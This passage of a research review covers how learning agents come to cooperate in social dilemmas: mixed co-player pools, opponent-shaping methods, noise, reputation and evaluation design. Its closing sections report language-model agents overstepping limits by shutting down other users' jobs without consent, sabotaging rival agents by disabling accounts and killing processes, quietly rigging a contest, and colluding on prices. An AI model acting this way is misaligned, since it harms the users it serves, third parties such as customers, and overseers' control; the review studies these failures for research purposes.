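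The length of each game may matter more, because a short game gives an agent little time to influence how its co-player adapts or to benefit from that influence. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point by cooperating in the first round and gains 2 points each time its co-player cooperates later. In the language models' prisoner's dilemma, which lasts ten rounds and has a discount factor of 0.9, the co-player must become about 9 percentage points more likely to cooperate in every remaining round to make up for the loss. In the 100-round game of Weis and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99, an increase of less than 1 percentage point is enough.

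The choice of co-players is the simplest explanation for why the language models became greedy. Piche and colleagues' ordinary training used self-play, and the small networks also ended up defecting when they trained only with other learners. The greedy language models are therefore what Weis and colleagues would predict. They are also evidence against the idea that varied pretraining is enough by itself to sustain cooperation, since their pretraining text covered many forms of reciprocity and they still stopped cooperating.

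Training against varied co-players is not always enough to produce cooperation. When Piche and colleagues kept the buffer of earlier versions of the agent but removed the alignment term, all three seeds became greedy in every game. The buffer did matter when the alignment term was present, since agents trained without the buffer fell back to greedy play in Split No-Comm. But earlier versions of an agent that is becoming greedy are mostly greedy too, so they give it little reason to work out whom it is playing, and few of them reward it for cooperating. A pool of scripted strategies would give the agent both incentives.

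Such a pool is easy to try, because Piche and colleagues have published their code and one run of their prisoner's dilemma takes about six hours on a single H100, a common data-centre chip. The experiment would involve switching off the alignment term, lengthening the games and playing half of them against random memory-one strategies. Testing the models against a fixed extortioner partway through training would then show whether they yield to it before they begin to cooperate with each other.

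## Tests by other groups: tournaments, noise, identity and larger groups

No other group appears to have repeated Weis and colleagues' February 2026 experiments, but others have tested related methods or changed conditions that the original experiments held fixed, such as the number of agents and whether their moves are ever carried out incorrectly.

Games in which all players share one reward give some support to the claim that varied co-players make agents more adaptable. *PopGen* (2026) used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. Cooks trained with more varied partners scored higher with unfamiliar partners, although the gains levelled off beyond four training partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) used a cooperative foraging task. When tested with new partners in new environments, agents trained in varied environments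 but only with copies of themselves did about half as well as agents whose training partners had also varied.

Nobody gains by defecting in these games, so they test adaptation but not cooperation in a dilemma. Melting Pot, the source of CleanUp-lite's parent game, includes dilemmas with unfamiliar co-players. There seem to be no published results on whether a more varied training pool makes agents cooperate in those dilemmas.

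### DUOS, a learned learning rule

The broadest comparison of shaping methods is a November 2026 tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, by Lee, Wang and colleagues. It covered the iterated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, the stag hunt and the Coin Game. Their entrant, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), uses a small trained network as its update rule, whereas LOLA and COALA-PG use rules derived by hand.

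A DUOS agent plays 20-round matches using a memory-one policy. After each match, the rule network receives a summary for the opening move and for each of the four outcomes: how often the situation arose, how often the co-player cooperated in it, how likely the agent was to cooperate, and what the agent earned on average. It then outputs a change to each of the agent's five cooperation probabilities. A single match can raise a probability from 50% to at most 73%, and three matches can raise it to 95%. The agent never sees its co-player's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

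Lee and colleagues trained the rule network on lifetimes of 100 matches. Each lifetime started from a random policy, so whatever the agent learned came from the rule. Training added random noise to the rule's changes and reinforced the changes that led to higher rewards in later matches. In the main stage, self-play and naive learners each had 40% of the weight, and co-players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected had the other 20%. A second stage added co-players trained to exploit the rule. This made DUOS harder to exploit in matching pennies but barely changed its results in the prisoner's dilemma.

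With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over its lifetime, the learner averaged 0.90 points per round, less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual defection. DUOS was therefore exploiting the way its co-player learned, as M-FOS and ShapeLLM had done.

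When two copies of DUOS played each other, by contrast, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. Pairs of agents from different training runs did about as well. DUOS receives no label identifying its co-player, so the same rule produced both the exploitation and the cooperation.

This looks like the mixed-pool result of Meulemans and colleagues, but in self-play the training credited each copy with the average of both copies' rewards. When one copy defects and the other cooperates, that average is 2.5 points. Cooperating therefore earns 3 points instead of 2.5 against a cooperator, and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector. Because cooperating is better in both cases, the self-play games were no longer a social dilemma.

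There is a reasonable argument for counting rewards this way. Both copies run the same rule, so any change to the rule affects both, and in a symmetric game their average reward is what either copy can expect. A developer choosing one rule for many copies would want to maximise that average. But the result doesn't show that agents trained separately on their own rewards would learn to cooperate. Lee and colleagues also trained a version only in self-play, with the same shared credit, and it cooperated fully after about ten matches. The shared credit was evidently enough, so DUOS provides no evidence that the naive learners in its pool contributed to cooperation.

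In Lee and colleagues' tests, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners had the second-lowest self-play score of the nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma. They then retrained M-FOS in pairs on Lu and colleagues' schedule, which gradually phases out the naive learners. Each agent was trained on its own reward, and the pairs averaged 2.99 points out of a possible 3.

The agents last trained against naive learners by update 650 of 1,024, so their cooperation lasted through several hundred updates of pure self-play. Naive learners may therefore be needed only to start cooperation. However, M-FOS is given both players' policies in this game, so it doesn't have to infer anything from play. In the Coin Game, the same schedule reached its target on only one of three random seeds.

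### The tournament

Each pair of methods played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, and a method's score was its average reward against the other methods. The LOLA entrant estimated its co-player's policy from that co-player's moves. These are the prisoner's dilemma results for the methods discussed so far.

| Method | Earns from a naive learner | Naive learner earns | Average over all co-players |
|---|---|---|---|
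| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 2.18 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.96 |
| Shaper | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 1.91 |
| Naive learner | – | – | 1.64 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.54 |

DUOS came first although it earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. Most of those losses were narrow, and the score is based on points earned, not matches won.

Agents that had trained only to exploit naive learners did badly against each other. When M-FOS played Shaper, M-FOS earned 1.42 per round and Shaper earned 1.35, not much more than the 1 point for mutual defection. Exploiters need to keep training against each other to become cooperative, and the tournament used them without further training. Agents from different developers might well meet for the first time without having trained against each other.

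In Chicken, both players earn 3 if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, that player earns 1 and the other earns 4. M-FOS and Shaper went straight. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, also went straight and earned about 0.1 per round against each of them. A DUOS rule trained on Chicken swerved against M-FOS, earning 0.98 to M-FOS's 3.87. Two copies of this rule playing each other averaged 2.90 each.

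So an adaptive agent can learn to yield in the game where LOLA agents kept crashing, at least when the penalty for a crash is much smaller than the 100 points they lost. Yielding didn't lead to a fair outcome, though, because M-FOS was no longer training and had no incentive to change.

Over all five games, DUOS had the highest normalised score at 0.815, where 1 would mean the best result in every game. Shaper scored 0.713 and M-FOS 0.614. The ranking depends on which methods take part. DUOS was first in Chicken until Lee and colleagues added Shaper, then dropped to third. In the Coin Game, the one game with movement, DUOS's update rule could only scale an ordinary policy-gradient step and learned to leave it almost unchanged, so DUOS was effectively an ordinary learner there.

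### Failed reproductions

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked their version of each method against its published results. They set the pass marks in advance for all but one follow-up check.

Advantage Alignment failed on all six seeds. Its released code was written for other games, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the prisoner's dilemma version, and they tried two sets of payoffs because the original paper doesn't give the ones it used. LOQA, a related method that shapes co-players through estimates of how they value their actions, succeeded on one of three seeds with the settings in its paper and on none with those in its code. Lee and colleagues left both methods out of the tournament.

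They also had to rebuild COALA-PG, which has no released code. Their version easily passed its check against naive learners and learned faster than the original. It failed the check in the mixed pool, scoring 0.035 when it needed at least 0.5. It also failed a follow-up check that used the original number of optimiser steps. So they entered the version trained only against naive learners, which came last in the prisoner's dilemma.

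The entrant had never trained in a mixed pool, so its last place is not evidence for or against the idea that such a pool leads to cooperation. The tournament also differed from its training. The entrant had learned to shape small networks over 20 matches of 10 rounds, but its tournament opponents included a naive learner with exact gradients, which it faced over 50 matches of 20 rounds.

The failed check in the mixed pool matters more. A reconstruction can fail because the original paper leaves out a detail, so this failure doesn't refute the result of Meulemans and colleagues. But it suggests that the result depends on settings that another group can't easily recover from the paper, and it leaves the sampled-play version with no outside confirmation. Lee and colleagues didn't test the 2026 method of Weis and colleagues, which uses ordinary training instead of the COALA-PG gradient and might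 be easier to reproduce.

### Networks and identity

Son and colleagues placed 32 agents on networks where each played only its neighbours, unlike in a mixed pool, where any agent can meet any other. The agents used deep Q-learning and saw only their co-player's last move. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. They generated 100 networks of each of three types and ran each network for 100,000 rounds.

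In randomly wired networks, most populations ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents was above 20%. Son and colleagues explain that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy twice in a row, which has much the same effect as caring less about future rewards. With their payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worthwhile as long as the discount factor is at least 0.2. In the game of Weis and colleagues it must be at least 0.5, so cooperation there would probably be more sensitive to the density of links.

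The distance between agents matters as well as their number of neighbours. In "small-world" networks that all had the same average number of neighbours, mutual defection stayed below 60% when agents were on average more than 3.5 links apart, but could exceed 90% when they were less than three links apart. Shorter paths apparently let defection spread through the population before cooperation could become established.

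When agents chose their own partners, knowing identities did harm partly because cooperators had more to learn than defectors, according to Son and colleagues. A defector only has to learn to defect against the partner it picks, while a cooperator is picked by many others and has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it. Agents that saw five or ten past moves relied less on identity.

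Being able to read the whole game history didn't stop Weis and colleagues' learners from defecting in the identity ablation. The identity information in that ablation was about a co-player's type and strategy, not which individual it was.

### Moves that go wrong

Weis and colleagues' agents always made the moves they chose. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's intended move is flipped with probability ε. A player who sees a defection then has to judge whether it was deliberate. The agents knew ε, learned how their co-player tended to respond, and chose moves partly for the reward and partly for what they would learn from the result.

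Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that its co-player means to cooperate after mutual cooperation. If the agent then sees a defection, the probability that it was an accident is

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p))

This exceeds one half only if p exceeds 1 − ε. The agent forgives a defection more readily when accidents are common, but accidents also make it harder to establish that the co-player is cooperative. The next table shows agents' estimates after 500 rounds against another agent of the same kind, and how often both cooperated over 5,000 rounds.

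| Noise ε | Estimate p | Chance that a defection was an accident | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 52% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 52% | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 36% | 25% |

The agents planned five rounds ahead, so their decisions didn't rest on one defection alone, but the collapse came at the same point. If both had always intended to cooperate, 15% noise would still have left mutual cooperation in 72% of rounds, so retaliation caused most of the loss. Once one agent retaliates, the other correctly concludes that the defection was deliberate and retaliates too. Each then expects less cooperation, which makes it quicker to retaliate.

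Mahadew and Shock found no such collapse against a fixed tit-for-tat player, which doesn't learn; cooperation declined more gradually. The collapse thus arises from two agents adapting to each other. Weis and colleagues rely on the same mutual adaptation to produce cooperation.

Agents that adapted faster cooperated less under noise. In shorter tuning runs at 5% noise, agents that revised their model of the co-player every 50 rounds cooperated with each other 82% of the time, compared with 16% for agents that revised it every five rounds. An in-context learner can change its behaviour after every round, so it could be vulnerable in the same way. But the agents in these runs updated their beliefs with a fixed formula, and a network trained with noisy moves might learn to be more forgiving. Adding noise to the mixed pool would be a simple way to test this.

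### Reputation in larger groups

In a group, agents may rarely meet the same co-player again, so direct retaliation has less effect. Reputation could take its place. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method in which agents learn how to rate others and how to use the ratings.

Each agent gives every other agent a score between −1 and 1, and the scores have no meaning at first. One part of the agent's network combines its scores with those of its neighbours, which amounts to gossip. Another part revises a co-player's score after the two have played. The agent chooses its moves based on the scores, and all these parts train on the agent's own game rewards. Ten agents, randomly paired at each step, played a donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3.

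COOPER agents cooperated 72.6% of the time on a network with a few highly connected hubs. PPO agents that received the same information, but had no components for processing reputation, ended up defecting. LOLA and Advantage Alignment also did worse than COOPER in the ten-agent game. Cooperation dropped noticeably without gossip, and it never emerged without scores based on the agents' own games.

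Cooperation was much lower in larger groups:

| Condition | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents | 72.6% |
| 30 agents | 39.8% |
| 60 agents | 33.6% |
| 10 agents, some gossip dishonest | 47% |
| 10 agents, everyone starts with the best reputation | 38% |

Song and colleagues suspect that gossip travels too slowly in larger groups, where agents are about three links apart instead of about one and a half. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their ten-agent experiments fully connected networks produced less cooperation than the other types, even though gossip there reaches everyone in one step. The larger groups may also have needed more training, since they trained for the same number of steps as the small one.

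The agents also learned a strange rule. In fully connected networks, they tended to defect against a partner they had just cooperated with, and to cooperate after they had defected. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation, which earns each of them 0.2, and mutual defection, which earns them nothing. Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium because an agent gains nothing by defecting once. It earns 0.5 and then loses 0.3, for the same total of 0.2.

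However, in the simplified description of the rule, an agent's next move depends only on its own last move. A co-player that always defected would therefore alternate between earning 0.5 and 0, averaging 0.25 per round instead of 0.1. If the description is accurate, nothing in the rule deters a persistent defector, and it isn't clear why the agents didn't learn this in training.

### Building reciprocity in

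A designer can also give an agent cooperative and retaliatory policies and a rule for switching between them, instead of waiting for reciprocity to emerge. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, did this for two-player games. Their agent sees only its own rewards. It learns a function Q that estimates the long-run value of a pair of moves, and a model that predicts how the co-player will respond. To estimate what an outcome is worth to the co-player, it applies its own Q with the two roles swapped:

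Q_C = Q(own move, co-player's move) + α · Q(co-player's predicted move, own move)

With α = 1, this approximates the two players' combined reward. In a single round with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating is worth 6 against a cooperator and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, the values are 4 and 2. The agent cooperates in both cases, so a selfish co-player can exploit it. In the iterated game, it earned 0.7 against a PPO agent, which earned 3.7.

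Morri and colleagues therefore added a second policy that subtracts the co-player's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far the co-player's moves fall short of what a cooperative player would do. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the second, hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperation.

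This worked very well in the prisoner's dilemma. Two PPO agents earned a combined 2 points per round because both defected, while a PPO agent paired with a switching agent earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6. The result was the same whether the switching agent had trained beforehand or learned alongside its co-player. In the stag hunt, the combined reward rose from 4 to almost the maximum of 8.

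The PPO agent learned to cooperate without a varied pool or a period of extortion, just as a naive learner does against tit-for-tat. But the switching agent cooperates because its designers gave it a stake in the other player's reward, so the experiment doesn't explain how two purely selfish learners could learn to cooperate. The method also assumes that both players have the same moves and roughly similar incentives, since the agent judges the other player's interests by its own.

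In CleanUp-lite, punishment was less useful. The switching agent mostly punished its co-player by zapping it, attempting 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two purely cooperative agents played each other. Its PPO partner cleaned somewhat more of the river than a PPO agent did when playing another PPO agent. The pair's combined reward was about 16, compared with 14 for two PPO agents and 18 for a PPO agent with a purely cooperative partner, but these differences were small relative to the variation between runs. A frozen player can't clean, so punishing it also reduces the punisher's own supply of apples.

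## What the findings mean for cooperative AI

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that cooperation deserved its own research field. They defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They kept the definition narrow so that the term would stay distinct from "aligned", "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI.

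Cooperation, in their account, depends on understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and having institutions such as norms or laws. For example, a driver in heavy traffic may let another car cross in front, but only if the other driver can commit to moving on instead of staying in the lane. The agents in the mixed-pool experiments came to cooperate even though they could only work out how a co-player behaves, and couldn't talk, make binding promises or appeal to anyone.

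*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and others, classifies failures in groups of AI agents as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Mutual defection between selfish learners is a form of conflict, so training that prevents it serves the aims of cooperative AI. The same training might also produce more collusion, which is cooperation that harms someone else.

It is harder to define what makes a single agent cooperative. *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, calls a formal definition "tricky". It also notes that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that negotiates good deals for them than one that always puts the common good first. If nobody wants to deploy a cooperative agent, it cannot prevent failures.

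### A route for agents with different owners

This preference for loyal agents is the best argument for the mixed pool. The agents trained there maximise only their own reward and cooperate because doing so increases it, so a company could offer such an agent without asking customers to put anyone else's interests first. The company wouldn't need a special learning rule or a central controller to set everyone's rewards. The varied co-players are also easy to produce, since each one in Weis and colleagues' work consisted of five random numbers.

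The learners that cooperated had trained together. A company can train its agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, but usually not against a competitor's next model. Nobody has shown that agents trained in separate mixed pools cooperate when they first meet.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Tilli, gives several reasons to distrust results from games like the prisoner's dilemma. The games are very simple, and their descriptions are probably in language models' training data. The models also react to how a game is worded and may recognise that they are being tested. They are not very goal-directed, so they may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing their own interests.

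The simplicity of the game is the only problem with the evidence from Weis and colleagues' small networks. These networks started from random weights, received only moves and rewards, and learned to pursue reward quite well. Tilli's last reason applies strongly to language models, which stopped cooperating when Piche and colleagues trained each one on its own rewards. In this respect, the small networks are better evidence than a language model that cooperates when someone asks it to play.

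### Fairness to weaker co-players

The COALA-PG agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperated with each other while extorting the naive learners in the same pool, and ShapeLLM exploited a language model while that model was learning. In both cases, the exploited side adapted to the other's behaviour without trying to influence it. In deployment, the exploited side could be a smaller model, an agent still learning from its interactions, or a customer who takes the best offer available.

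The theory gives no reason to expect an agent to stop extorting co-players that don't demand the larger share themselves, since only that demand pushes it to stop. Tilli's list of agent properties includes impartiality, which means not cooperating better with some counterparties than others for reasons irrelevant to cooperation. An agent that shares equally only with co-players strong enough to insist on it would rate poorly on impartiality.

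Joint welfare is a poor measure of exploitation because it ignores how the total is divided. An extortioner with a factor of 3 and a fully cooperative co-player together earn 86% of the maximum, but the extortioner gets three quarters of what they earn. The Foundation's course gives an example in which joint welfare misses the problem completely. Two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Going together gives 2 points to the friend who gets their choice and 1 to the other, and going separately gives both nothing. If the Stravinsky fan always goes to Stravinsky, a learning co-player is never rewarded for choosing Bach and learns to go along. The total is 3 points, the same as if they had both gone to Bach.

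Extortion can leave the weaker side worse off than mutual defection would. M-FOS, ShapeLLM and DUOS changed their behaviour while naive learners trained, and pushed the learners' payoffs below the mutual-defection level. The weaker side does better than under mutual defection when the extortioner's strategy is fixed and the co-player responds well to it.

A more promising reply is that an agent can't single out weak co-players if it can't recognise them. The exact-gradient simulations support this, but only for memory-one agents, which had to treat all co-players alike. Sequence models can infer from the history of play which co-player they are facing, and more capable models will presumably do this faster.

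Weaker agents could also learn to defend themselves. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment models did so against a new agent trained to earn as much as possible from them, but this evidence comes from one model family playing small games.

People have a defence too, since many withhold cooperation from an extortioner even when this lowers their own payoff. They have to notice the unfairness before they can refuse, and delegating to an agent makes this harder. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell goods on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents didn't know they were losing out. The experiment did not test for extortion in the technical sense.

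### Cooperation at someone else's expense

The prisoner's dilemma has only two players, so any outcome that is good for both counts as good. Many real dilemmas also affect other people. Suppose two shops buy the same item for €10 apiece and can sell it for €13 or €14. Ten customers will buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The first number in each cell is the first shop's profit.

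| | Second shop charges €14 | Second shop charges €13 |
|---|---|---|
| **First shop charges €14** | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| **First shop charges €13** | 30, 0 | 15, 15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging €14. If the shops move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, they gain a combined €10 and the customers lose €10. An agent trained on its shop's profit would get no signal that this form of cooperation is unwelcome.

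Dafoe and colleagues list collusion as a potential downside of cooperative AI, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations as a case study. Language models also collude readily. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical wholesale prices competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

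*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes similar behaviour in auctions, where every model tested used a messaging channel to form a cartel, although no prompt had suggested it. The agents took turns at the profitable trades. Simpler learners can collude without messages. Fortune reported on a study in which trading bots settled into cautious trading that was profitable for all of them, and passed up aggressive trades that looked more profitable.

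These results support one reply to the collusion objection, that the risk exists with or without a mixed pool. They don't show that mixed-pool training would leave that risk unchanged. If the training made cooperation between selfish agents more reliable, it would probably make cartels more reliable too.

The training pool could also include the people whom collusion harms. A pool for pricing agents might contain customers who stop buying when sellers raise prices together, or a regulator who fines the sellers. No experiment covered here has tried this. It would also change the method, because someone would have to decide whose losses count. The mixed pool is appealing because it leaves each agent's reward unchanged.

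### Agents that yield

An agent that adapts well can itself be exploited, like the frozen agent that Weis and colleagues trained another agent to exploit. A company would have good reason not to deploy such an agent, and its competitors would have good reason to build agents that exploit it.

The best reply is that the frozen agent had trained only against tabular agents, whereas agents in the mixed pool also meet learners that try to extort them, and might become harder to exploit as a result. Weis and colleagues don't report freezing a mixed-pool agent at the end of its training and training an exploiter against it, so there is no direct evidence for this reply. It is also in some tension with their explanation, which requires the agents to remain open to influence, because a co-player would have no reason to cooperate with an agent that nobody could influence.

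Still, an agent can be open to influence without giving in completely to extortion. An extortioner with a factor of 3 earns 9q/7 points per round from an agent that cooperates in a fraction q of rounds. If q is below 7/9, the extortioner earns less than the 1 point per round it would get from mutual cooperation. Cooperating in just under 7/9 of rounds, rather than all of them, lowers the agent's own payoff by only about 0.1 points per round. An extortioner that can still learn would then do better to cooperate fairly, if the agent would reciprocate.

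Training on reward alone can teach an agent to refuse extortion only if the extortioners it trains with respond to refusal by softening their demands. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives punitiveness as an example of a tendency that can promote cooperation in one context and conflict in another. In Chicken, where a standoff is much worse for both players, two agents that refused to yield would keep crashing.

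### Other ways to make cooperation pay

Designers can also change the game so that even a simple learner cooperates. The table shows what an agent earns in one round of the prisoner's dilemma under four such changes. The first row is the ordinary game.

| Change | Both cooperate | Only the co-player defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the co-player's reward | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
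| Subtract half of any inequality | 1 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exchange incentives (DRIVE) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Contract: defectors pay the other player 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that counts others' welfare adds a fraction w of the co-player's reward to its own. Cooperating lowers its own reward by 1 point and raises the co-player's by 2, so cooperating is worthwhile once w exceeds ½. This approach requires developers who are willing to build agents that sacrifice some of their users' interests. It also makes the agent cooperate with everyone, and greedy agents easily exploited the cooperators that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards. A retaliatory policy, like the one Morri and colleagues added, can prevent this exploitation.

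Inequity aversion, which subtracts part of the difference between the two rewards, is less generous. With the coefficients in the table, an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator but still does better by defecting against a defector. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, so where the agents start still affects which one they reach. The Foundation asks students in its course why, without outside pressure, companies would avoid training inequity aversion into their agents, which suggests that it doesn't expect companies to do so voluntarily.

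Agents can also reward or penalise each other. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that most such methods depend on the size of the rewards. In MATE, an earlier method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Cooperation requires

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting the other player and S for being exploited. With the payoffs here, x must be at least 1. If every payoff is ten times as large, x must be at least 10, although the dilemma itself hasn't changed. LIO, in which agents learn how large their incentives should be, also lost much of its cooperation when Altmann and colleagues rescaled the payoffs.

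Their own method, DRIVE, uses differences in reward. When an agent's latest reward is at least as good as it expected, it reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The reporter adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. Suppose an agent earns 2 by exploiting a co-player that has been averaging −1. The difference is −3, so the exploiter ends up with −1 and the co-player with 2. They swap payoffs whatever the scale of the rewards.

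Each agent now does better by cooperating, whichever move the other makes. But every agent has to report its rewards honestly and accept the penalty in its own training, and comparing rewards makes sense only if both agents measure them in the same units. Altmann and colleagues prove that the incentives favour cooperation, but not that the agents will learn to cooperate.

Contracts, like the mixed pool, don't change the agents' goals. If each agent must pay the other 1.5 points for defecting, a purely selfish agent will cooperate even in a single round. However, someone must be able to detect a defection and collect the payment, and both agents must agree to sign. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, which compared contracts, mediation, reputation and repeated play using the same language models and games. Contracts and mediation worked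 best and reputation was less effective, though the researchers don't consider this result final.

Training against a mixed pool of co-players can produce cooperation without enforcement, but only if agents play a long game with the same co-player and, judging by other groups' experiments, not too many moves go wrong. It helps little where agents meet once or can't see what the other did. Contracts suit single meetings well, provided that someone can verify what happened.

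### How current agents behave in groups

Experiments with recent language models show how agents behave when their users' interests conflict. The experiments can't confirm or refute the proposed training mechanism, because the researchers compared finished models and didn't vary the co-players in training.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a coordinator using the same model achieved 64%.

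Much of this was miscoordination. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In another setting, agents placed group orders for food or travel, and one user had a special request. The agent responsible for ordering was almost always sent the request, but it had often placed the order before the message arrived. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply reran them. This rule is a small institution, and it is hard to see how training against varied co-players would have replaced it.

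Some behaviour was closer to exploitation. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so someone judging by group performance alone would have seen the takeovers as an improvement.

Conflict was more open in one of Anthropic's experiments, where three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without knowing about the others at first. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though often after locking the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled.

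In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents peacefully agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, quietly tilted the terms by looking for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the others eventually conceded.

In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic found that the agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. Anthropic attributes such failures to the agents' similarity, which is a reason to be careful with tests that use only copies of one model.

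### What an evaluation should measure

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* notes that developers mostly build and test AI systems in isolation. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* recommends also studying properties that appear only in relation to other agents. For agents from a mixed pool, this means testing them with several kinds of co-player and keeping the results for each kind separate.

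Judging agents by their average score alone can reward exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma tournament of *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, about 60% of DUOS's lead over LOLA came from the pairing with a naive learner, from which DUOS took more than LOLA did. The learner earned far less with DUOS than with LOLA, but its payoff didn't count towards either agent's score.

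Tests of cooperation between equals should pair agents from separate training runs, preferably from different developers. Otherwise, cooperation might depend on the similarity between copies or on habits that agents share from training together. Some tests should include moves that go wrong by accident, since these can set off retaliation.

In tests with naive learners, the important measure is the learner's score, both during its training and after it has had time to recover. In the game used here, 1 point each is a fair result, and a learner that gets less than 0 would have done better to refuse all cooperation. Researchers should also run the test with weaker language models and with people, and ask the people afterwards whether they thought the outcome was fair.

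To test an agent against exploiters, evaluators can freeze it and train a new agent against it for as long as their budget allows. Testing it against a fixed extortioner is also useful. Evaluators should record the exploiter's payoff as well as the agent's. If the exploiter earns more than the 1 point per round it would get from mutual cooperation, its developer has no reason to prefer cooperation.

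Finally, some games should affect people who aren't playing. Pricing games are convenient for this, because sellers with identical costs should compete their prices down to roughly the wholesale price, and anything customers pay above that measures the harm. Evaluators would need to run these games with and without a messaging channel, since Anthropic's sellers matched prices even when they had no private way to talk.
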